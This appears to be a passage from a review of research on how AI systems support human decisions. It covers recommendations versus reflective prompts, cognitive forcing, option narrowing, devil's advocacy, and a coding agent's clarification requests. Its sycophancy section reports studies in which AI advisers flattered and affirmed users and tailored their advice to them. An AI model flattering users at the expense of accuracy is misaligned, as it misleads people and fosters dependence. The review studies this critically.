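An assistant can also respond to a plan the person has already made. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that does this with one that gives direct recommendations, using a simulated investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose from 31 funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. Each participant built a portfolio without help and then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

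RecommendAI had a button that produced a list of funds to add or remove. ExtendAI required people to write down what they intended to do and why. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, such as a note that two funds overlapped. It was instructed not to recommend specific funds. Both ran on GPT-4o, and people could use each only once.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
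| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in the decision beforehand | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, but the evidence is weak, because the number of countries added varied far more between people than between assistants, and RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. The team reported no significance tests, which is sensible with 21 people.

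With RecommendAI, twice as many people felt confident beforehand as felt satisfied afterwards, while with ExtendAI the two shares were equal. The researchers suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or felt less ownership of the decision and blamed the assistant when it turned out badly. One participant said they had followed RecommendAI without thinking much, but another said they had probably reflected more with it.

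ExtendAI's weakness was staying close to what people already thought. Some participants read its comments mainly as confirmation, and one worried that this would make them overconfident. If Maya writes that she wants Mill Lane because it is quiet, an assistant that only improves her reasoning might never mention a better flat on another street.

This experiment can't show which part of ExtendAI mattered, because people who used it made a plan first, put their reasons into words and received comments instead of named funds. A version in which people wrote the same kind of plan but then received recommendations for specific funds would show whether writing the plan was enough.

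### Deciding before or after the advice

The same advice can have different effects depending on whether people see it before or after making their own decision. In earlier experiments that Le and colleagues review, people who saw the AI's answer first decided faster and felt more confident, but they were more likely to stick to that answer when it was wrong. Making people decide first reduced this overreliance, but radiologists who had already made a judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

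*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes the same problem in the investment study. People can fixate on an early recommendation before they have thought for themselves, and feedback can arrive after they have settled on a plan. One participant in Reicherts and colleagues' study said that by then you treat comments as noise because you want to believe in your own idea. Participants who were still making up their minds got more out of ExtendAI.

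People seem much more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are unsure of their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. When the two differed, people who had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had given the highest. This link held after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right. The analysis was exploratory and covered 206 answers, but it suggests that deciding first gives little protection to someone who is only guessing. If Maya knows nothing about the city, asking which flat she prefers before recommending one may not make her much more critical of the recommendation.

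The order in which people answer and see advice also affects how far laboratory results apply to chatbots. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when it is right. Twenty used more than one step, typically having people answer before seeing the advice and again afterward. But people often turn to a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. If committing to an answer makes people more resistant to advice, these experiments may underestimate overreliance in ordinary use.

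### Summaries during a search

People often have to decide when to stop looking for information as well as what to choose. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant called SERA that helps with both. People compared two options by revealing one piece of information at a time. They could type notes and ask SERA to summarise them. SERA then asked a reflective question about their priorities or what they still needed to know. The summaries were either gist summaries, which gave the overall meaning, or verbatim summaries, which kept the details.

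SERA worked only from people's own notes, so it gave them no new facts about the options. Any improvement had to come from people organising what they had found, thinking about it or looking further. The study therefore complements the house-price experiment, where the benefit came from information.

In the first of two experiments, 54 people chose between flats, investments and medicines. In the second, another 54 people made choices in invented situations. They lost 3 points for each piece of information they got and earned 50 for choosing the better option. In both experiments, people were more accurate with SERA, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. In the second, they chose the better option about 18 percentage points more often with SERA than without it.

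However, they also looked at about nine more pieces of information. They lost 28 points for this, at 3 points each, while an accuracy gain of 18 percentage points earned them only 9 points on average. Bonus points for identifying the most important facts may have made up some of the difference. By the study's scoring, SERA may have improved people's choices by getting them to search more than the choice was worth. For a year's lease, though, the extra search could easily be worthwhile.

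Neither form of summary was clearly better. In the second experiment, gist summaries made people more confident, and they helped accuracy more when facts came in random order, but overall accuracy was about the same. Quan and Chin suggest that gist summaries help people avoid searching too long. The data don't yet support this, since 44% of people with gist summaries and 42% with verbatim ones stopped at about the right point. Systematic comparison early in the search was more common with verbatim summaries (31% of cases, against 11% with gist summaries).

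### Narrowing the choice

An assistant can remove the worst options and leave the final choice to the person, which falls between recommending one option and describing them all. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a 10-by-10 map to put out. An AI trained on the game blocked some of the burning squares, and the player had to pick from the rest.

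The AI rates every possible move, and the program rescales the ratings so that the best move scores 1 and the worst 0. The player can choose any move that scores within ε of the best. If four moves score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves the first two. When ε is 0, the AI in effect makes the decision, and when it is 1, the player can choose any move. The program also gives every move except the best a small random boost, so that the results change gradually as ε changes. This makes it easier to find the best value of ε by trying several with real players.

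At the two extremes, either the AI or the person plays alone, so the best setting should do at least as well on average as either. In the game, with ε at around 0.1, people scored 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Nearly all of the gain over unaided players therefore came from the AI, and the players' choices added the rest. That small addition is still notable because much weaker players improved on the AI's score without having to judge when to trust it.

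An earlier study helps explain why narrowing works. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people identified objects in 1,200 images, choosing from labels that a classifier had shortlisted. Unless the images were very easy, people were more accurate with shorter lists, as long as the list included the right label. They also did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could pick something else. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people with that freedom gave a wrong answer when the list included the right label more often than they gave the right answer when the list omitted it.

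A longer list can make people less accurate when the AI is unreliable. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared a single prediction, the classifier's top ten, and a variable list that was longer when the classifier was less certain. On one group of hard images, unlike those the classifier was trained on, people got 52% right without help, 51% with the variable list, 41% with one prediction and 30% with the top ten. On easy images that were also unlike the training images, people did better with one prediction or the top ten than with the variable list.

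Flat hunting differs from these tasks because Maya has information about herself that no classifier has. That could make her final choice more valuable, but it also makes removing options for her riskier. An assistant that searches 200 listings and shows her two has narrowed her choice, even though she is free to look elsewhere. If she doesn't know what it left out, she can't tell whether she would have preferred one of those flats.

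### Whether options just give people more work

One objection to all this is that people use an assistant to save effort, and a list of options or arguments hands the work back to them. Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more thought than a recommendation. The experiments give the objection some support:

| | With a recommendation | With evidence or own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, all 12 houses | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
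| Word puzzles, each decision | 28.9 seconds | 48.5 seconds |
| Investments, each revision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Investments, workload out of 100 | 52.5 | 57.0 |

People judging house prices took no longer when they saw evidence on all three prices, and made slightly better judgements. The puzzle solvers spent two thirds more time and were no more accurate, so the objection is right for them.

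In the investment study, writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. Once people had ExtendAI's comments, they started trading slightly sooner than people given recommendations. So most of the extra work came from explaining their reasoning, and an assistant that sets out the evidence itself can avoid much of it. The rise in reported workload was small compared with the differences between people, and almost half of the participants still preferred ExtendAI.

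A recommendation and supporting information can also work together. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study of airline pilots in which one tool recommended an airport and another highlighted problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. Pilots accepted the second tool more readily and relied on it less blindly, but they decided faster when they had both.

### How few of these experiments use a chat

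Most of these comparisons used forms, buttons and panels. Reicherts and colleagues allowed a single exchange with each assistant, and SERA's conversation consisted mainly of summaries and follow-up questions. Very few experiments vary the number of options in a chat with a language model. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people either two or four responses to moral dilemmas, with a compromise and a way of reframing the problem as the extra two, but its 31 participants chose from a list. Research on advice from several AIs at once is also limited, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

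Each house in Le and colleagues' experiment had one correct price, so people had to weigh evidence but never had to give up one thing they wanted for another. Maya does face that kind of trade-off, and the way the assistant presents it may affect what she gives up. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that people in a conversation still respond to how a choice is worded and tend to favour whatever is presented as the existing arrangement, though the strength of both effects varied between problems. If the assistant treats Mill Lane as the plan and Station Road as a change to it, Maya may lean towards Mill Lane for that reason alone. An experiment on trade-offs in chat would therefore need to vary both how many flats the assistant shows and which one it treats as the starting point.

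## Experiments with people: challenging assumptions

Setting out options doesn't test a person's reasoning. Maya can compare two flats carefully and still choose Mill Lane because she wrongly believes that its bus runs all night. In Miller's example, the trainee anaesthetists who did best looked for evidence against their first idea. An assistant can find such evidence for Maya or ask her to look for it, but either way it has to question something she has said.

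### Four ways to challenge someone

"Challenge" covers several acts, and each requires the assistant to know something different:

| What the assistant does | Example | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false premise | "The Mill Lane bus stops at 11pm." | The fact, from an up-to-date source |
| Points out something neglected | "You'll be sleeping during the day, and there's a school next door." | What affects the decision, and what Maya has already considered |
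| Argues the opposite case | "The best argument for Station Road is that you'd never depend on a bus." | True facts about the alternative, but not which flat is better |
| Asks a reflective question | "What would make you regret this flat by January?" | Enough about the subject to ask something she can use |

Maya can check a correction by looking up the timetable. The assistant will find it harder to tell whether she has neglected something, because it sees only what she types. If she hasn't mentioned noise, she may have forgotten about it, or she may have already stood outside the flat and listened. Arguing the opposite case is easy for a language model, but it can write a good argument for Station Road without knowing whether she would be happier there.

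*Questions* (2025) draws on Socratic questioning to sort reflective questions into types for a proposed "reflection machine", which would question people about a pending decision and about the machine's own recommendation. In experiments, such questions have worked better when the assistant also had something to say about the subject, even though asking them seems to require no knowledge of it.

### Making people think before they see the answer

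Early work tried to make people think harder without disputing their views. The method, cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, chose the ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while in the forcing versions they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

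| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, which nearly cancelled the gain on the questions the AI got wrong. People with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong.

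People found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they trusted and liked them only slightly less, and those differences weren't significant. The paper's abstract therefore overstates how much people disliked forcing when it says that they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The stronger finding is that people who trusted or liked the system less did better when it was wrong. This is a correlation, and it could simply mean that people who notice a system's mistakes trust it less.

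Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy demanding thought, the share who got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) moved closer to a real challenge by turning the AI's explanation into a question. The AI asked whether a conclusion followed from the reason given, instead of stating that it didn't. Among 210 participants, those who got questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than those who got no feedback or got the AI's verdict with an explanation. Microsoft now presents the technique to designers as an example in *AI-framed questioning*, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users.

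More recent work supports letting people think first, provided they have time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people make a reasoned decision about a realistic scenario from a set of documents, and varied when they could use a language model and how long they had. According to the University of Chicago, people who started alone produced many more arguments of their own when they had enough time, but extra time made little difference to people who had the model from the start, once they had seen its arguments.

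### Criticising the person's own argument

Forcing people to pause doesn't tell them what is wrong with their reasoning. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that tries to. Participants judged house prices, as in Le and colleagues' experiment, but also ticked the features that supported each prediction. A statistical model then worked out how confident it would be in that prediction from those features alone, and looked for three kinds of problem:

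1. The argument is incomplete if adding a feature the person left out would noticeably change the model's confidence.
2. A feature is unreliable if removing it would make the model more confident.
3. The argument is in conflict with another if the evidence could also support a different price.

For each problem, the system first asked how the person's confidence would change. It then gave the model's figure and compared both with past sales. Suppose Maya says Mill Lane must be quiet because it is a side street. A model of noise complaints might give a 70% chance that she is right based on that fact alone, but only 45% once it includes the school next door. The assistant would ask how sure she is, given the school, before telling her either number.

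The experiment compared this system with an ordinary recommendation, with evidence for and against every price (the "evaluative AI" approach), and with no AI. The critiques were particularly effective at reducing overreliance, mainly among people who were more educated, knew the housing market or were very familiar with AI. But they also made people more likely to reject the model's correct answers, and people found them more mentally demanding.

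Some of the reduction may have come from hiding the model's prediction rather than from criticism. The system never showed the prediction, and in Le and colleagues' experiment, hiding it was enough to reduce overreliance without making people much better at judging prices. Both forcing and critiques seem to make people more reluctant to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Questions that come with information

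In *Thinking Assistants* (2023), Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni tested reflective questions on a decision with no right answer. They asked 80 people to consider whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more to them for the next five years. One group wrote a diary. The others talked to a chatbot that either only asked questions, only gave advice, or offered some guidance and then asked a question. In one example, the chatbot that did both talked about what brings fulfilment and what a person might compromise on, then asked, "What aspects of your life are non-negotiable for you?"

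Raters counted the reasons and strategies in each diary or conversation and found an average of 2.7. People whose chatbot combined guidance with questions produced significantly more of these than each of the other three groups. They also revealed more about themselves than people who got only advice.

People who received only questions were disappointed. Some found the questions hard to answer, and one said they "weren't really going anywhere". Of the 20 people who received only advice, 8 said the messages were too long or contained too much. The likely explanation is that a little information gives people something to react to, as a sample flat does for Maya.

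However, the four groups gave similar ratings for how deeply they had thought and how much insight they had gained. Park and colleagues attribute this to people judging their own thinking poorly. It is equally possible that the extra reasons didn't matter much to the people who gave them. A longer list of reasons doesn't guarantee a better decision, and the study didn't track what anyone did afterwards.

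The team then built a version for people choosing a research career and collected 223 conversations. Users responded positively to about 65% of its messages, but most treated it like an ordinary chatbot and expected answers. Those who kept expecting answers were about half as engaged as those who went along with its questions, perhaps because they only wanted a fact.

*Critical Inker* (2026) describes a writing tool whose chatbot asks about the logical links in a user's argument. Early comments suggested that the chatbot prompted some reflection but sometimes asked about points users felt they had already addressed.

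### Climate decisions in the classroom

In a larger experiment, Gousopoulos (2026, *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*) studied 270 secondary-school students who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI assistant that asked for evidence, raised counter-arguments and mentioned people the student had overlooked, but refused to make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher. The third had ordinary lessons on the same content.

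Before and after, each student completed a worksheet covering seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Students scored 1 to 4 points on each step.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with the AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 |
| Investigation with printed questions | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 |

The AI group gained 3.4 points more than the group with ordinary lessons. The investigation accounted for 2.0 of those points and the AI for the other 1.4. Compared with printed questions, the AI helped students most with what comes after a choice, which is planning how to carry it out (0.44 standard deviations) and how to monitor it (0.52). It helped least with comparing the options (0.13).

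Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each group, and 90 students may amount to only three or four classes, so one very good teacher could account for some of the difference. The AI group also had a short lesson on checking an AI's claims, which may have made those students more careful in general. Within that group, students who checked the AI against the sources more frequently also improved more, but keen students would probably both check more and learn more. The follow-up worksheet came soon after the lessons, so it can't show whether the students kept the habit.

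### Arguing against a group's favourite

When several people decide together, they can settle on a favourite before sharing what each of them knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could prevent this. They had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everyone could see four ratings for each candidate, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but each member's own information pointed to a different person. The groups had to combine what they knew to find the right answer.

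The facilitator ran on GPT-5. After each new message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for likely usefulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and playing devil's advocate. If the best response scored above 70, the facilitator wrote and sent it. A devil's advocate message named the group's favourite and gave reasons to prefer a specific rival, in fewer than 75 words. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings unless someone mentioned them. In some groups, everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

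| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Private facts shared about that candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who saw a devil's advocate message | – | 56% | 76% |

Groups with either kind of facilitator were much more successful. People also revealed significantly more private facts with the shared facilitator, though still fewer than half. With private facilitators, the increase was too small to rule out chance, but groups spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone already knew.

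Part of the improvement may have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging the candidates better. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Some of these groups may have had two votes for the best candidate even without a facilitator, and needed help only to persuade the third member. Counting individual votes for the best candidate would measure judgement better.

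The experiment also can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, since almost everyone saw summaries too. The shared facilitator had an advantage that an assistant in a real meeting would seldom have. Its printed instructions listed which ratings each member held, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's teaching without knowing the rating.

### Wanting pushback and trusting agreement

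People often say they want an assistant to disagree with them. One participant in Park and colleagues' advice group wrote, "It would be great if the chatbot challenged my thinking". *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same wish from 2024 interviews with 18 employees of a large technology company. The employees discussed a real work problem with a tool in which GPT-4 played a designer, an engineer and a machine-learning researcher. They valued colleagues who questioned their ideas and wanted the tool to do the same. One wondered whether it would ever tell him that an idea was bad.

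But they trusted the tool most when it suggested what they already had in mind. When it proposed something unfamiliar, they wanted sources or an explanation. They gave colleagues more credit because they knew those colleagues' track records and what they cared about. This seems a reasonable way to treat a stranger's advice, and it implies that an assistant needs to give better evidence when it disagrees than when it agrees. Adavi and colleagues had instructed the characters to build on each other's ideas, so the interviews show that people missed being challenged, but not how they would have reacted to a challenge.

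Some people become less keen on being challenged when they see what it involves. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, showed five professionals early designs for a decision tool at Tableau, a data-analysis company. Four preferred direct recommendations for improving their reasoning, one preferred Socratic questions, and none wanted provocations, which they called "confrontational" and "unhelpfully vague". One complained about vague "why" questions. Five people are too few to establish a general preference. They objected mainly to the vagueness and the tone, and did want to see hidden assumptions and alternatives.

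The finished tool challenges people less directly. It lists the assumptions behind a decision, links each one to passages in a report that support or contradict it, and switches off those with too little support. The user can read the passages and switch an assumption back on. In a study with 13 people, raters who didn't know which tool had been used judged the reasons people wrote with this tool to be better than those they wrote with ChatGPT 5 Pro. The tool also organised the whole decision into steps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of questioning assumptions.

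### Sycophancy, the opposite failure

An assistant that never challenges the user can be worse than one that does so clumsily. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If Maya says Mill Lane is perfect because of its night bus, a sycophantic assistant praises her planning and doesn't mention that the bus stops at 11pm.

Human advisers flatter people too, so it is useful to ask whether AI does it more. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advice in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before the final decision, some chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with another participant, and the rest got no advice. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the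 human advisers.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £26 | £28 | £30 |
| Adviser affirmed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% | – |
| Adviser openly challenged it | 0% | 3% | – |
| Words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. They also noticed that it agreed with them more. With both kinds of adviser, people who noticed more agreement tended to see the adviser as less manipulative. A company that relied on such ratings to improve its assistant could easily make it more sycophantic.

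The AI seems to have adapted its view to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. This could be flattery or sensible advice to people who had explained that they needed the money.

Despite the difference in ratings, donations didn't differ significantly between the groups. This is fairly weak evidence that the advice had no effect, because the averages are uncertain by about £4 in either direction. There is also no correct amount to donate, so the experiment can't show whether agreement made anyone's judgement worse.

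Cheng and colleagues addressed the effect of agreement more directly in a paper in *Science*, which Maier and colleagues cite. They conclude in its title that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". This is compatible with the donation result, because intending to help others is different from giving money. Cheng and colleagues also found AI more sycophantic than people. Maier and colleagues criticise that comparison because most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people tend to argue. In their own experiment, the AI was still more sycophantic than ordinary participants who chatted under similar conditions.

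Comparing AI with people can't isolate the effect of agreement, because the AI also wrote eight times as much as the people did. An experiment could isolate it by giving everyone the same assistant, having it agree with half of them regardless of the facts, and using a decision with a known best answer.

### The case against challenging people

A challenge can be wrong. *Critical Inker* reports 87% accuracy in judging whether arguments were valid, so about one judgement in eight was mistaken. If an assistant wrongly tells Maya that the night bus has stopped running, she may give up the flat that suits her best. This risk is real, since Tian and colleagues found an increase in rejected correct answers. Showing the source reduces the risk because Maya can check the timetable herself. Phrasing the challenge as a question is a weaker safeguard, since "Are you sure about the bus?" still makes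 her doubt it.

Others object that challenging people is paternalistic. Maya may have good reasons that she hasn't mentioned, and whether quiet is worth a longer commute is for her to decide. People may also reject unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea, according to evidence cited by Buçinca and colleagues. But challenging only those who ask would miss someone who is wrongly sure that the bus runs all night, because they have no reason to ask. It seems better to separate facts from priorities. Telling Maya when the last bus leaves still lets her decide, while telling her that she cares too much about quiet takes the decision away from her, unless she has said something that conflicts with that priority.

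The extra mental demand in Tian and colleagues' experiment supports the complaint that constant questioning is tiring. But participants there had to work through every type of problem the system found in their argument. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator held back if it had recently intervened or if the group was already disagreeing, and people in those groups reported no more mental effort than people without a facilitator. When and how often an assistant challenges people may therefore matter more than whether it challenges them at all.

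The most serious objection to challenging people is that it can steer them. An assistant that argues the opposite case chooses which alternative to promote and which facts to mention, and even a question directs attention. Tian and colleagues point out that most systems of this kind lead people along the AI's line of reasoning instead of starting from their own. Córdova and colleagues told their facilitator not to reveal what type of message it was sending, so participants may have mistaken a devil's advocate argument for the facilitator's real opinion. That instruction is hard to justify outside an experiment. An assistant can say that it is arguing the other side on purpose, and it can criticise its own recommendation as readily as Maya's.

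### When a challenge is worth making

Tian and colleagues suggest that a system could challenge someone only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, taking account of the stakes, the time available, and how confident the person and the AI are. They didn't use such a rule in their experiment, but its logic is easy to write down. Let *w* be the probability that Maya's current choice is wrong, *h* the chance that a challenge makes her switch if it is wrong, and *f* the chance that it makes her switch if it is right. If the better flat is worth *L* more to her than the other, and considering the challenge costs her *c*, then

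value of a challenge = L × [w × h − (1 − w) × f] − c

In the earlier example, choosing the wrong flat meant a loss of 7. A challenge might change her mind half the time when she is wrong and a tenth of the time when she is right. If there is a 40% chance that she is wrong, such a challenge is worth 0.98, before subtracting the effort of considering it. If the chance is only 10%, its value is −0.28, so it does harm even if considering it takes no effort.

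High stakes alone therefore don't justify a challenge. Multiplying the loss by ten turns 0.98 into 9.8, but it also turns −0.28 into −2.8. It matters most whether the challenge changes people's minds more often when they are wrong than when they are right. The stakes then determine how much good or harm it does. Reversibility also affects the size of the loss. If Maya can leave after a month, a wrong choice does her less harm, so the assistant has less reason to interrupt.

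Strong evidence helps a challenge correct wrong beliefs while rarely overturning right ones. Suppose the assistant can show her the bus timetable, which would change her mind 80% of the time if she is wrong but only 1% of the time if she is right. Even with a 10% chance that she is wrong, the challenge is worth 0.50, easily enough to justify one sentence. This fits Adavi and colleagues' interviews, in which people asked for sources when the tool suggested something new.

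A newcomer like Maya is more likely to be wrong about the city than someone who knows it, so she is more likely to need a challenge, but she is also less able to recognise a bad objection. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, critiques reduced overreliance mainly among people who knew the subject. A newcomer may therefore benefit more from a specific fact she can check than from a general invitation to examine her reasoning.

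The experiments give some evidence about the expertise condition, and the interviews give some about the sources condition. None of these studies varied the stakes or how easily people could reverse their decision, so the support for those two conditions comes from the arithmetic, which uses made-up probabilities. To estimate *h* and *f*, researchers would have to challenge people who are right as well as people who are wrong, and report how often each group changes its mind.

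## Deployed assistants: records of use and developers' rules

Most people in the experiments so far were making decisions that researchers had invented. Records of ordinary conversations cover real choices but rarely include what happened afterwards. Developers' published rules describe how a company wants its assistant to choose between asking, proposing and disagreeing.

### People deciding with other people

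In *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) counted what people do when they help each other decide without an AI. They took 955 Korean conversations about food and travel from a public collection. They drew up a set of labels, checked samples against their own judgement, and then had GPT-4 label all 15,476 utterances, allowing more than one label for each.

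| What the speaker did | Share of utterances |
|---|---|
| Gave or asked for relevant information | 45.2% |
| Responded to a suggestion or to information | 37.4% |
| Suggested something | 12.9% |
| Narrowed the options ("How about pizza or pasta?") | 9.3% |
| Asked an open question ("What do you feel like eating?") | 6.4% |

Speakers made suggestions twice as often as they asked open questions. Nearly half of their suggestions narrowed the choice, often to two options, and 63% came without a reason. So people behaved more like an assistant that proposes and compares than like one that interviews. They may not have needed to interview each other because they already knew each other's tastes and budgets, whereas an assistant that Maya has never used has only her first message.

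They also rarely said no outright, which matters for an assistant that proposes a flat and waits for a correction. Of 5,785 responses, only 112 were open rejections. Another 1,299 rejected the idea indirectly, by naming something else, dodging the question or giving a reason against it, and 902 put the decision off. If the assistant recommends Mill Lane and Maya replies "Is there anything by the river?", she is probably turning Mill Lane down. People may be blunter with a program, since they don't have to spare its feelings, but the study didn't include any conversations with programs.

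About 73% of the conversations ended in a decision. Of the mental shortcuts Kang and colleagues examined, ruling out options one feature at a time, such as dropping everything that costs too much, was most strongly linked to reaching a decision. It appeared 6.86 times in conversations that reached a decision for every time it appeared in one that didn't, compared with an average of 2.43 for all shortcuts. The researchers call such rules highly effective at ending a discussion.

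The data are too limited to support that conclusion. This shortcut made up 1.6% of the 3,416 they found, so the ratio compares roughly 48 uses with 7. People may also start ruling things out because they are nearly ready to choose. And nobody asked the speakers later whether they had enjoyed the meal, so we don't know whether the conversations that ended in a decision ended in a good one.

### Misunderstandings in chat logs

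*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Omar Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations between people with logs of people talking to language models. Grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking what someone meant or correcting a misreading. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Co-author Eric Horvitz had developed LookOut, a program that chose between asking and acting, by 1999.

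The team also found that early failures of grounding predicted breakdowns later in the conversation. A clarifying question at the start would sometimes have prevented the breakdown. But a muddled or difficult request can cause both the early misunderstanding and the later breakdown, and in those cases a question might have changed little.

Logs also miss the people who don't complain. They show when someone corrects the assistant, but a person who gives up and phones a letting agent, or who accepts a flat they will regret, looks much like one who got what they needed.

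### A coding agent that stops to ask

Companies that run assistants have far larger records of their use than outside researchers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its requests for clarification rose faster than users' interruptions.

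In most tests of unprompted behaviour, models seldom asked anything. Those tests mainly used short questions, whereas an agent can get stuck at many points in a programming task. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

Claude itself sorted samples of these stops and interruptions by their cause. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
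|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
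| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

The agent therefore stopped most often to offer a comparison, and clarifying a vague request was a distant third. In the largest group of interruptions, some users were presumably supplying facts that the agent should have asked for, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each action to letting the agent act and correcting it. That strategy did best in the two-flat example, provided that the user notices mistakes.

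None of this shows that a particular question led to better software. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models probably needed less correction, and the staff had also had four months to learn how to use them, so these figures are not good evidence that fewer interruptions led to better work.

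A developer could measure the effect of an agent's questions by running an experiment inside the product. Whenever the agent was about to ask a question, the program could randomly let it ask half the time and make it continue on its best guess the other half. The developer could then compare how often users kept the resulting code. For decisions like Maya's, the developer would also have to ask people months later whether they were happy with their choice, which is slower and more intrusive.

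### Twelve clinicians at work

Interviews can reveal what people were trying to do, which logs often leave unclear. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked through complex written cases with a language model. The first seven used the model as they liked. The team then designed 14 visual displays of an AI's reasoning and showed them to the other five, who also tried the model with and without guidance.

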